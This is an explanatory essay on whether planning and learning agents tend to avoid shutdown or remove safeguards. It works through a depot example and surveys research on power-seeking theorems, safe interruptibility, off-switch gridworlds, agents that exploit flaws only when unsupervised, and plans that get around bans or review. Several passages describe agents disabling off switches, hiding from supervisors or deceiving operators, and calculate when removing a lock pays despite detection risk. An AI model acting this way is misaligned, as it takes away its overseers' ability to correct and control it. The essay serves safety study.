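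Planners that maximise their average reward tend not to end up in any one given resting state, so they tend to avoid shutdown. A robot, for example, will tend not to stay for ever on one particular spot in a room, though it may well cross that spot. Shutdown is a resting state that the agent can't leave, so the agent can only end up elsewhere if it never shuts down. If the depot's program has one possible future when switched off and twelve others when left on, staying on is best for 12 goals in 13.

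These theorems cover agents that see the whole state of a finite environment and act optimally. Some hold for every discount factor, but they require the branches to match each other in certain ways, a condition the paper describes as hard to satisfy.

### When removal only adds outcomes

Unlike an off switch, a lock on the solvent store leaves the program running and able to make choices. Suppose the depot must fill its bay with one of 12 products for the whole season, and the lock leaves only 4 of them within reach. Suppose also that removing the lock takes no time, always works and has no other effects. The argument then has four steps.

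1. After the removal, the program can still ship any of the 4 products it could ship before.
2. The best value it can reach without the lock is therefore at least as high as with it, whatever its goal, because the highest number in a larger set can't be lower.
3. Removal is strictly better when the best of the 12 products is one of the 8 behind the lock. Otherwise it makes no difference.
4. If someone draws goals by a method that treats the products alike and produces no ties, each product is best equally often. Removal is then strictly better under 8/12, or two thirds, of goals, and makes no difference under the other third.

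The first two steps don't rely on orbits or random goals, so they hold for each goal separately, including one that a designer chose carefully. Only the figure of two thirds depends on how the goals are drawn. In the tree with A on the left, a quarter of goals favour the smaller branch, because its outcome isn't available in the larger one. In the lock example, the smaller set lies inside the larger one, so no goal favours keeping the lock.

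Even among methods that treat the products alike, the share of goals that removal helps can vary a lot if ties are possible. If each goal counts 6 of the 12 products as equally good and the rest as worthless, removal helps only when all 6 good products are behind the lock, which is true of about 3 percent of such goals. If each goal accepts only one product, the share is again two thirds.

### What breaks the nesting

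In practice, removing a safeguard usually carries some penalty, and even a small one can change the result considerably. Suppose each product's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, as before, and removing the lock subtracts 0.01 from the value achieved. Leaving the lock alone is now better under the third of goals for which removal made no difference, because removal brings no gain to offset the penalty. Removal is better under 64 percent of goals. With a penalty of 0.1 this falls to 42 percent, and removal stops being better under most goals at a penalty of about 0.064.

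A risk of detection has a similar effect. Suppose an inspector catches the attempt with probability *r* and the managers then shut the program down, an outcome worth 0. Removal is better if (1 − *r*) times the best value behind the lock exceeds the best value in front of it, which is true for 2/3 × (1 − *r*)⁴ of goals. If *r* is 10 percent, removal is better for 44 percent of goals.

Removing the lock can also rule out an outcome. For example, one of the four permitted products might have a customer who buys only from depots with a certified lock. That product is best under one goal in twelve, and keeping the lock is now better under those goals. Removal is still better under eight in twelve, a majority, but it is no longer at least as good under every goal.

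All of this assumes that shipping a product with the lock on counts as the same outcome as shipping it with the lock off. If goals can distinguish the two, as in Gallow's model, there are 16 outcomes, 4 with the lock and 12 without it. The sets no longer overlap, and the case becomes a larger version of the tree. Removing the lock is then best under three quarters of goals, and keeping it is best under one quarter.

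| Situation | Removal better | No difference | Keeping the lock better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and certain removal | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Removal costs 0.01 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Removal costs 0.1 | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| 10% risk of detection | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| Removal closes off one former outcome | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Goals can value the lock itself | 75% | 0% | 25% |

A planner that maximises its average reward over an endless run is a special case. Three days without shipments don't change that average, so the nesting still holds after a temporary loss of this kind. It doesn't hold when there is a risk of permanent shutdown, because a longer run doesn't make up for that risk, as in the break-even calculation.

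### Which outcomes to count

The original depot shows how much the count depends on the choice of outcomes. The depot has 15 possible plans for a day, counted in whole tonnes, and 3 of them break the safety limit. If random goals give each plan its own value, removing the limit is strictly better under 20 percent of goals, compared with half when goals put a positive value on each tonne.

The two answers differ because the values of neighbouring plans aren't independent when a score counts tonnes. Swapping the values of two plans produces a score that no longer counts tonnes. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this by counting only rearrangements that are still permitted goals. At the depot, the natural rearrangement is to swap the value of a tonne of solvent with that of a tonne of freight, which turns every goal that the limit hinders into one that it doesn't.

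Their example of such a swap comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects items. Suppose the reward at the end of a game depends on the items collected. An algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first will find a sword in those rooms. If it has learned to stay in the first room with a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave.

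Counting goals can also favour opposite choices, depending on whether the goals reward actions or results. The player starts on a platform and has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down the ladder. Suppose that every other move leads to death. If goals reward the first move itself, a move other than climbing down is best under at least four fifths of the goals in every orbit. If goals reward later situations instead, most of them favour climbing down, because staying alive keeps more situations within reach.

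### Planners that don't find the best plan

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They call a decision rule retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, a rearrangement of those settings leads it to the larger set. The counting result also holds for retargetable rules. A rule that makes the same choice whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

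A simplified game of Pac-Man illustrates this. It has three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and a fruit is worth most in four of them. In those four, an agent that picks the best ending always survives, and one that picks at random with a strong bias towards higher values survives with a probability of at least 99.3 percent. An agent that picks at random among the endings worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two of the six cases and has an even chance in the other four.

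The result even covers an agent that deliberately picks the worst ending, which also survives in four cases out of six. So for any decision rule that responds only to the values of the outcomes, the theorem reflects how many outcomes lie on each side, not how well a planner pursues its goal.

This limits what the theorem can add to the claim about thorough search. One of the listed rules draws *k* options at random and takes the best. Suppose a planner uses it to choose among the 12 products after the lock is gone. Averaged over all the ways of rearranging a goal, the planner picks one of the 8 formerly locked products two thirds of the time, whether it draws one option or a thousand. With a single draw, the chance is two thirds for every goal. With a very wide search, the planner almost always picks a formerly locked product for two thirds of goals and almost never does for the rest. A wider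 search therefore makes the choice depend more on the goal.

They speculate that more capable algorithms, including planners, will be more retargetable and so show the tendency more strongly. A learning algorithm called DQN isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the item rewards, so changing those rewards can't send it elsewhere. A better explorer could be steered to more places. We can therefore conclude little from the counting result about a planner too weak to reach what lies beyond a safeguard.

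POWER has a similar weakness. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example that compares a state with two easily reached outcomes to a state with three outcomes, two of which each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The second state has more POWER by the definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error would be very unlikely to find those two outcomes, so in practice it can do more from the first. The paper therefore also defines a version of POWER based on the plans that an agent knows how to make.

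### Resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), uses a different model. As Tarsney describes it, the agent's environment consists of separate regions, and the agent decides how to allocate resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the resources allocated at one time produce new resources later. A spending cap would be easier to represent in this model than a stop switch, because a cap directly limits what the agent can allocate. But the model's conclusions apply only to situations that its rules describe fairly well, and Tarsney objects that theorems with such specific assumptions give limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

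### Positions that power can't rank

In Tarsney's decision trees, the nested case is the simplest way for one position to offer more power than another. Other pairs of positions are harder to compare, because no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair.

His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, a lottery decides which of four products the depot will ship. The program can influence the lottery either by striking out one product, which leaves each of the others a one-third chance, or by favouring one product, which gives it a one-half chance and each of the others one-sixth.

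Suppose three of the products are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0. Striking out the worthless product guarantees a score of 1, while favouring a good one gives an expected score of 5/6. If only one product is worth 1, striking out another gives a one-third chance of getting it, while favouring it gives a one-half chance. A method of drawing goals can treat the four products alike and still produce almost only goals of the first kind or almost only goals of the second, so no single ranking of the two positions can predict the choice in both cases.

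So a planner that accepts most outcomes will choose plans that protect against the few bad ones, while a planner that accepts only a few outcomes will choose plans that make those more likely. A safeguard can restrict either ability without restricting the other. For example, an insurance rule that prevents the worst losses might not hinder the first planner at all but greatly hinder the second.

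Tarsney expects the theory to predict more in the case of absolute power, which means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than that. Positions close to it are nearly as good, because small changes in what an agent can achieve make only small changes in its expected score.

Suppose a planner has only one outcome available under its restrictions and would have 1,000 without them, with values drawn at random as for the 12 products above. If detection is again worth 0 and its risk is 10 percent, removing the restrictions is still better under 90 percent of goals, compared with 44 percent for the lock. At a risk of 50 percent, the figures are 50 percent and 4 percent. The risk of detection breaks the nesting in both cases, but the larger gain from removing the restrictions makes up for it under far more goals.

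Tarsney doesn't claim that such opportunities will arise, and in a world like today's even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power. He also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. A manager who signs every waiver gives the depot's program the same kind of power over solvent, and the program can get past the limit without taking away any power the manager would have used.

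### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not dispute that the theorems are correct, but he thinks they fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim about disempowering humanity. In his view, they support at most the claim that agents would resist being shut down, and this resistance matters mainly if the agents are already pursuing something disastrous. The original paper conjectures that agents would go further and seize resources at everyone else's expense, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

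The nested case avoids most of this because it concludes much less. But Gallow's point still applies to the lock, which is a case of a lost outcome. If the managers would treat the program differently afterwards, it may no longer be able to do some of what it could do before.

Thorstad's next objection is that the problem might be easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland, perhaps counting different numbers of sheep, but can never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding enough harmless states. Someone might reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but that means giving up the method of counting states, which was the reason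 to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

The depot example can include an equivalent of Dreamland. Suppose the managers add 88 harmless options, such as painting the bay in different colours, each a separate outcome available with or without the lock. Only 8 of the 100 outcomes then require removing the lock, so removal is strictly better under 8 percent of goals instead of 67. It still isn't worse under any goal. If the colours are available only while the lock is in place, removal gives up 88 outcomes to gain 8, and keeping the lock is better under 88 percent of goals. So the nested argument still holds when the planner keeps the extra options, although its two-thirds figure doesn't, and it fails when removing the lock would take them away. The real program's score counts only tonnes, so painting the bay doesn't change how it ranks plans.

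Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any particular agent by considering how its goals could be rearranged. An agent that values being shut down will seek shutdown, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. One might reply that such an agent is lucky to have those values. Thorstad answers that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that he couldn't easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal.

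For a planner with a known score, this objection doesn't apply to the nested argument, which uses no rearrangements and compares the best plan with the lock to the best plan without it under that one score. The objection applies fully to the figure of two thirds, which comes from counting rearrangements. That figure would help predict what a trained system does only if training made the rearranged goals about equally likely, and Thorstad points out that the original model includes neither learning nor training.

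*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considers goals compatible with an agent's training. This could matter in the depot. Suppose the program learned its goal by trial and error while the lock was in place, so that training settled how it values the 4 permitted products but not the other 8. If the best permitted product has a value of 0.8, and the other values are still random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that something behind the lock is better is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. If the best permitted product is worth 0.95, the chance is 34 percent. Both figures assume that training taught the program nothing about the locked products. A program that had learned why solvent is dangerous might rate all of them low, and then the chance could be close to zero.

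## Check whether the planning method responds to the restriction

Assumption 4 is that the planning method treats the restriction as something that can change. If the method leaves a lock out of its calculation, the planner won't try to remove it, however much it would gain by doing so. In a learning system, whether the method accounts for the restriction can depend on one term in the learning rule, as researchers found while trying to build robots that people could interrupt safely.

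### Interrupting a robot without teaching it to avoid interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, people shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, and a robot that learns from its rewards comes to prefer sorting, the opposite of what its designers wanted.

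Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of an event in the world, so the robot's records look as if it had chosen to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it still learns to act as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers because the person's decision gives it information.

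Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, behave differently here. Both keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate for that step towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, even if an operator imposed it.

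Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, action *a* earns 1 point and leads to the second state, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, *a* earns 1 point again, but an operator sometimes imposes *b*, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing *a* is worth 2 points if nobody interrupts, and always choosing *b* is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, always choosing *a* is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to choose *b* and never enters the state where the operator could act, while Q-learning keeps choosing *a*. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified version estimates the next state's value using an action drawn from its own policy, even if the operator imposes a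 different one.

The paper also covers an ideal planner that no real computer could run. It follows the best plan for the first model in a fixed list that fits everything it has observed so far. Even when people interrupt it with a probability that rises towards 1, it learns to act, on average over time, as if they would never interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The proof relies on keeping the interruptions out of the planner's models.

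### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural-network algorithms on small grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. Its route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends, leaving it with about −100 points. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button, but the designers want it to ignore the button.

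In "AI Safety Gridworlds", an algorithm called A2C learned to press a button that disabled interruptions. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, behaved as if there were no interruptions, but only after the researchers changed their code so that it learned from the action that took place instead of the one it had proposed.

A second environment tests the opposite skill, which is avoiding interference with the agent's own actions. The agent can collect 5 points by drinking whisky on its way to gold worth 50 points, but most of its moves are then random and it struggles to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it. Leike and colleagues attributed this difference in behavior to Sarsa learning the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning, Rainbow's usual rule, learns the value of the best possible policy. Designers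 want an agent to ignore interference from an off switch but to take account of damage to its ability to act.

### When the action carried out is not the one chosen

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation was incomplete. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the ordinary kind, a function

*P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*),

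which gives the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this is simply the probability with which π chooses *a*. The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act. It can also describe a worn motor or random noise.

Suppose the depot's managers install a filter between the program and the loading crew. The filter reduces any order for more than 2 tonnes of solvent to 2 tonnes and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. If the program orders 4 tonnes of solvent and no freight, 2 tonnes go out, which earns 6 points.

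Langlois and Everitt compare several objectives that a learning algorithm might satisfy. These all lead to the same best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, but to different policies in the paper's setting.

**Reward maximisation** means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, given everything that happens to the policy's actions. The solution is therefore the best policy with the filter in place. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that score well, have this objective. So do other black-box methods, which use only the score, without information about how the environment works.

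**Bellman optimality.** The estimates must satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × E[max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ an action there. *P*<sub>A</sub> does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without the filter. Q-learning converges to it, provided that the agent carries out every action in every state again and again. A filter that never fails would prevent this, because the depot would never ship 4 tonnes of solvent and the program would have no data on it. Orseau and Armstrong deal with the same problem by letting interruptions fail some of the time, with a chance that shrinks towards zero.

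**Virtual policy value.** The next action *a*′ comes from the agent's own policy π. *P*<sub>A</sub> is again absent, so this version of Sarsa also learns as if there were no filter.

In the empirical policy value objective, the next action *a*′ is the one taken after any intervention. The equation values the present action as if it will go ahead unchanged, but accounts for interventions at every later step. Langlois and Everitt show that this objective sometimes has no solution.

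We can compare the objectives at the depot over ten days without discounting. Suppose the maintenance crew can remove the filter only if it starts on the first day, and that the bay closes while the crew works. The table shows what a program that fully satisfies each objective would do and how many points it would earn.

| Objective | Removal takes one day | Removal takes three days | Removal impossible |
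|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | removes the filter, 108 | keeps it, 100 | 100 |
| Bellman optimality or virtual policy value | keeps it, 60 | keeps it, 60 | 60 |
| Empirical policy value | removes it, 108 | removes it, 84 | 60 |

The reward maximiser decides whether to remove the filter exactly as in the earlier examples, and if it keeps the filter, it orders 2 tonnes of each product. Under Bellman optimality, the program assigns 12 points to an order for 4 tonnes of solvent on every day. It predicts 120 points if it keeps the filter and fewer if it closes the bay to remove the filter. It therefore orders 4 tonnes every day and earns half of what it predicted.

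The program with the empirical objective credits the first day's order with 12 points but predicts only 6 for each of the other nine days, for a total of 66. It predicts a higher total from removing the filter, even when removal takes three days. Ordering 2 tonnes of each product would have earned 100 points, but the program never learns to do that because it always values its current order as if there were no filter.

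### Two ways to respond

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer the world into states where interventions restrict it less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that reduce the intervention in the present step, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger a constraint or by looking harmless to an inspector. Reward maximisation allows both incentives, the empirical objective allows only the state incentive, and Bellman optimality and the virtual objective allow neither.

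The word "adversarial" is too strong for some of these cases. At the depot, a program that orders 2 tonnes of solvent because the filter would cut a larger order is responding to a policy incentive and doing what the managers want. The state incentive is closer to getting past a safeguard.

The incentives can be derived from diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. An algorithm can have an incentive to respond to the intervention rule only if two paths lead from the rule to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. The diagram allows a policy incentive if the paths meet before they reach any state of the world, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

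Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, doubt that such diagrams are always reliable, and list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the affected work. In one example, a recommender system chooses content by predicted clicks. The diagram suggests that the system has no reason to change its users' opinions. But if its builders fitted the predictions to past users' behaviour, the way people react to recommendations affects what the system learns to choose. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only when the rules that determine the non-decision variables don't depend on one another. This criticism doesn't affect the claim that Bellman optimality ignores the filter, because that claim follows from the equation without any diagram.

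### The experiments

In one experiment, Langlois and Everitt let an agent choose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but one time in ten it ended up in the one it hadn't chosen. In the simulation, completing the task earned 0 points and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1. In reality, the same actions earned 2 and 3. Whenever the agent reached reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and, if the simulated agent exploited the flaw, aborted the real task, which gave the agent −3 points.

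They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment and include the one episode in ten that goes to the other place.

| Policy | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
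| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

However long they trained, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa valued the real exploit at 3 points and received −3. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation, an effect of the state incentive. The evolution strategy needed far more data than the others but found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor.

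In versions of the two gridworlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated on the off switch, probably because training was unstable. Virtual Sarsa learns the value of its own policy yet behaves like Q-learning, which contradicts Leike and colleagues' earlier explanation.

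No algorithm got both gridworlds right, but the experimenter can make one do so by choosing what it records. If Q-learning recorded the move it chose after drinking the whisky instead of the random move that took place, the randomness would be treated as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

In a further test, the intervention reversed the agent's preferences among three actions. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved unlike every other algorithm, and Langlois and Everitt left its analysis to future work. Orseau and Armstrong had also left methods that search directly over policies as an open question. This gap matters because researchers now train many large systems with policy-gradient methods.

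### Work since 2025

Recent guides to safe reinforcement learning still describe supervisors that override actions. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), agents learn to avoid the actions that an overseer would have blocked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, which estimates values, learn from the action carried out and not only from the one proposed. According to Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this is not enough to remove the incentive. Empirical Sarsa follows the same advice and still has a state incentive, because it also uses the modified action when it values the next state.

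*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares two algorithms on a landing task. The experimenters set the rule for interventions so that it sometimes triggered one even when the agent behaved as an expert would. Both algorithms learned to avoid interventions, one by landing successfully and the other by staying away from the ground. In another test, the policy should have settled on its starting behaviour. Instead, because interventions ended episodes early, it shifted to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed.

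With masking, the agent can choose only permitted actions, so nobody has to override it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on slippery ground beside lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

### What a plan search has in its model

A program that searches over explicit plans has no learned values to update, so how it responds to the restriction depends on what its model contains. If the model includes the filter and the effect of removing it, the search behaves like the reward maximiser in the table.

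If the model doesn't contain the filter, no plan gains anything by removing it, but the program's predictions are wrong whenever the filter acts. At the depot, the program predicts 120 points and earns 60, though it could have earned 100 by ordering within the limit. It also orders 4 tonnes of solvent every day, and all 4 would go out if the filter failed. A reward maximiser that can't remove the filter would order 2 tonnes. The managers would at least see the daily orders and know what the program would do without the filter.

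A program that leaves interruptions out of its model can't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. People would want the agent to finish or secure its work beforehand, but Orseau and Armstrong suggest that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

Keeping the filter out of a model that learns from data takes deliberate effort. If the program records its orders next to the points earned, it learns about the filter, because its data show that ordering 4 tonnes of solvent earns 6 points. If it records shipments instead, it learns that 2 tonnes of solvent alone earn 6 points, and it has to extrapolate to predict 12 for a shipment of 4. Deleting the days on which the filter acted is not a safe solution either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce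 a bias. According to *Interruptibility*, a short wiki entry on GreaterWrong, their paper advises that a model-based learner should update after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The depot's program would then record 12 points on a day that earned 6, and it would never correct the error.

The program could instead treat the limit as permanent, like the earlier program whose model treated the lock as a fixed part of the building. Its predictions would be right as long as the limit stayed in place, and it would have no reason to remove the filter. This works only if the program never models the limit as something it could change. That is easy to arrange in a scheduling program, but much harder in a system that learned its model from a wide range of human writing, since that writing describes people removing locks and filters.

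Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, which suggests a test. The managers can move the filter's limit from 2 tonnes to 3, let the program update its model as usual, and compare its plans before and after. If its orders for solvent rise from 2 to 3, its model includes the filter. If it orders 4 both times, its model probably doesn't. To find out whether the program also models the filter as removable, the managers can give it a simulated maintenance crew and increase the removal time from one day to three. A reward maximiser would switch from removing the filter to keeping it. If a system's policy is frozen after training, the test has to include retraining, because the policy won't adapt even if the training process that produced it would.

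## Estimate how common and how deep such plans are

Assumption 5 is that the search can reach plans that get past the safeguard. It fails for a program that can only choose shipments, but is harder to judge for a planner that can write software, send messages or give orders to a maintenance crew. Such a planner can almost certainly represent some plan that gets past the safeguard. Whether the assumption holds then depends on how many such plans there are and how much a search has to get right to find one.

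### Neighbours of a blocked plan

The best-known reason to expect many plans that get around safeguards comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment. It describes a search that settles on a plan X, which people dislike and rule out. Whatever made X score highly is probably true of similar plans too, so the search may next settle on the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover.

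In the article's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every officially scheduled drug, and it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay people to hand out the heroin, and then to advertise it. Each penalty works until the AI improves and new options enter its plan space, so a patch's success with one version is weak evidence that it will work with the next.

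According to Arbital, this pattern should appear only under three conditions. The system must choose plans for their results, or run some other search with the same effect. The domain must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbours of X. And people must lack an exact definition of what they value there. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough, because designers who forbid a program to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and see that none of them serves the same purpose. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching it to tell it which positions are good.

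The depot's 15 daily plans are as easy to check as tic-tac-toe. Suppose instead that the program writes maintenance orders in free text and a crew carries them out. The managers forbid it to remove the lock, but it could have the crew add a second door to the solvent store. Whether that matters depends on how quickly scores fall from one neighbouring plan to the next. A job that closes the bay for *d* days and then allows 12 points a day scores more than leaving the lock alone only if the horizon is longer than 6*d* days. Over ten days, only one-day jobs meet that condition, so if the door takes two days, the ban on removing the lock is enough. Over 100 days, any job of up to 16 days meets it, and over 1,000 days, any job of up to 166. The managers therefore have to think of more jobs as the horizon grows.

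As practical evidence, Arbital notes that people often respond to a ban with something that barely complies with it, as the banks did with their new products. The article also argues that the boundary people want is usually more complicated than the words for it. For example, the set of poisonous molecules has a very irregular shape, even though "poisonous" is a single word.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Orseau on interruptible agents, has suggested that an AI could learn what a set of patches has in common. A person who read that the program may not remove the lock, add a door or keep solvent in the freight shed would conclude that the managers want no more than 2 tonnes a day to leave. A planner that drew the same conclusion would need no further patches. Armstrong leaves open whether enough examples could teach an AI the other restrictions people want, and whether it might learn to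 manipulate the people who supply the examples. Arbital's discussion is more pessimistic, on the grounds that labelled examples are unlikely to cover every dimension of what people care about. At the depot, the patches all limit one measurable quantity, so a few might be enough, but the managers could then also have written the general rule themselves.

Arbital recommends approving kinds of plan in advance instead of forbidding bad ones. The depot's managers could replace free text with a menu of approved jobs. They would lose a useful repair if they left it off the menu, but they may lose the lock if they left a dangerous job off a list of banned ones.

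In the comments under the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of this but doubts that it will matter. He thinks a design that maximises something with a few hand-written exceptions is "totally doomed" for many reasons, so he expects reasonable people to build something else. The article's author replies that he expects relevant advanced systems to maximise something over a rich space sooner or later, whatever their designers intended. The depot's program is exactly the kind of design Christiano rejects, so the problem applies to it on either view.

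### Rebuilding an idea from harmless parts

Designers might try to block a line of reasoning instead of a finished plan. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that this becomes less reliable as an AI gets better at solving problems in general. He imagines an AI trained to drop any thought that resembles deceiving its operators. The operators' reviews slow its work, and the AI treats the delay as an ordinary technical problem. It applies general techniques that worked on other tasks, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from a different angle. Together, these steps produce a plan that avoids review, although no single step looks like deception.

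Soares calls the story "unlikely, implausible, overly-specific" and doesn't expect a real AI's reasoning to match it in detail. He argues that if deceiving the operators would help the AI, that is a useful fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at finding such facts. Training it to avoid one kind of thought does little harm to its other work, but training it not to combine useful techniques in new ways would severely damage its ability to solve problems.

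Soares sees at least two solutions. Designers could make deception useless to the AI, so that it can consider deceiving its operators and correctly conclude that it wouldn't help. This means making one of assumptions 1 to 3 fail. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its techniques in this way, which Soares thinks would take a far better understanding of its workings than people expect. The essay isn't based on an experiment. It gives a reason why a block on reasoning could fail, but doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

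### A plan drawn at random

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger, makes a much bolder claim about how common dangerous plans are. Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all writable plans, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone. He reasons that success at something so hard usually takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. He adds that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats, and that people are both a threat and a source of material. He says this holds for the vast majority of such plans, though not all.

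In the depot example, we can count schedules to check a much milder claim, that most successful plans remove the lock. Each day the program can choose one of the 15 shipments or order the one-day removal, so there are 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion, ten-day schedules. Exactly 51,689 of them earn at least 100 points, and all but one of these remove the lock. The exception ships 2 tonnes of each product every day and has no room for waste. A schedule that removes the lock on the first day can earn up to 108 points, so thousands of slightly wasteful versions still reach 100. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader guesses that Bensinger's claim rests on similar reasoning, that dangerous plans succeed more easily and so have more successful variations. The reader doubts that this holds once short plans get more weight.

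The reader's doubt is justified in the depot example. Suppose a schedule is a list of commands, each naming an action and a number of days from one to ten. There are 160 possible commands, so let each additional command make a schedule 160 times less likely. The exception, the schedule that leaves the lock alone, takes one command, to ship 2 tonnes of each for ten days. The shortest schedule that removes the lock takes two. When each schedule is weighted by its shortest description, the exception now accounts for at least 97 percent of the total, even though the schedules and the target are the same.

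If the target is 101 points, however, every successful schedule removes the lock, whatever the weights. Much therefore depends on Bensinger's condition that the goal be extremely hard, since the weights don't matter when a goal can't be reached with the safeguard in place. But if the depot could also build a second loading bay, it could reach 101 points with the lock still on, and the answer would again depend on the weights. For a goal such as emulating a brain, nobody can list the routes to success and check whether all or only some of them are dangerous.

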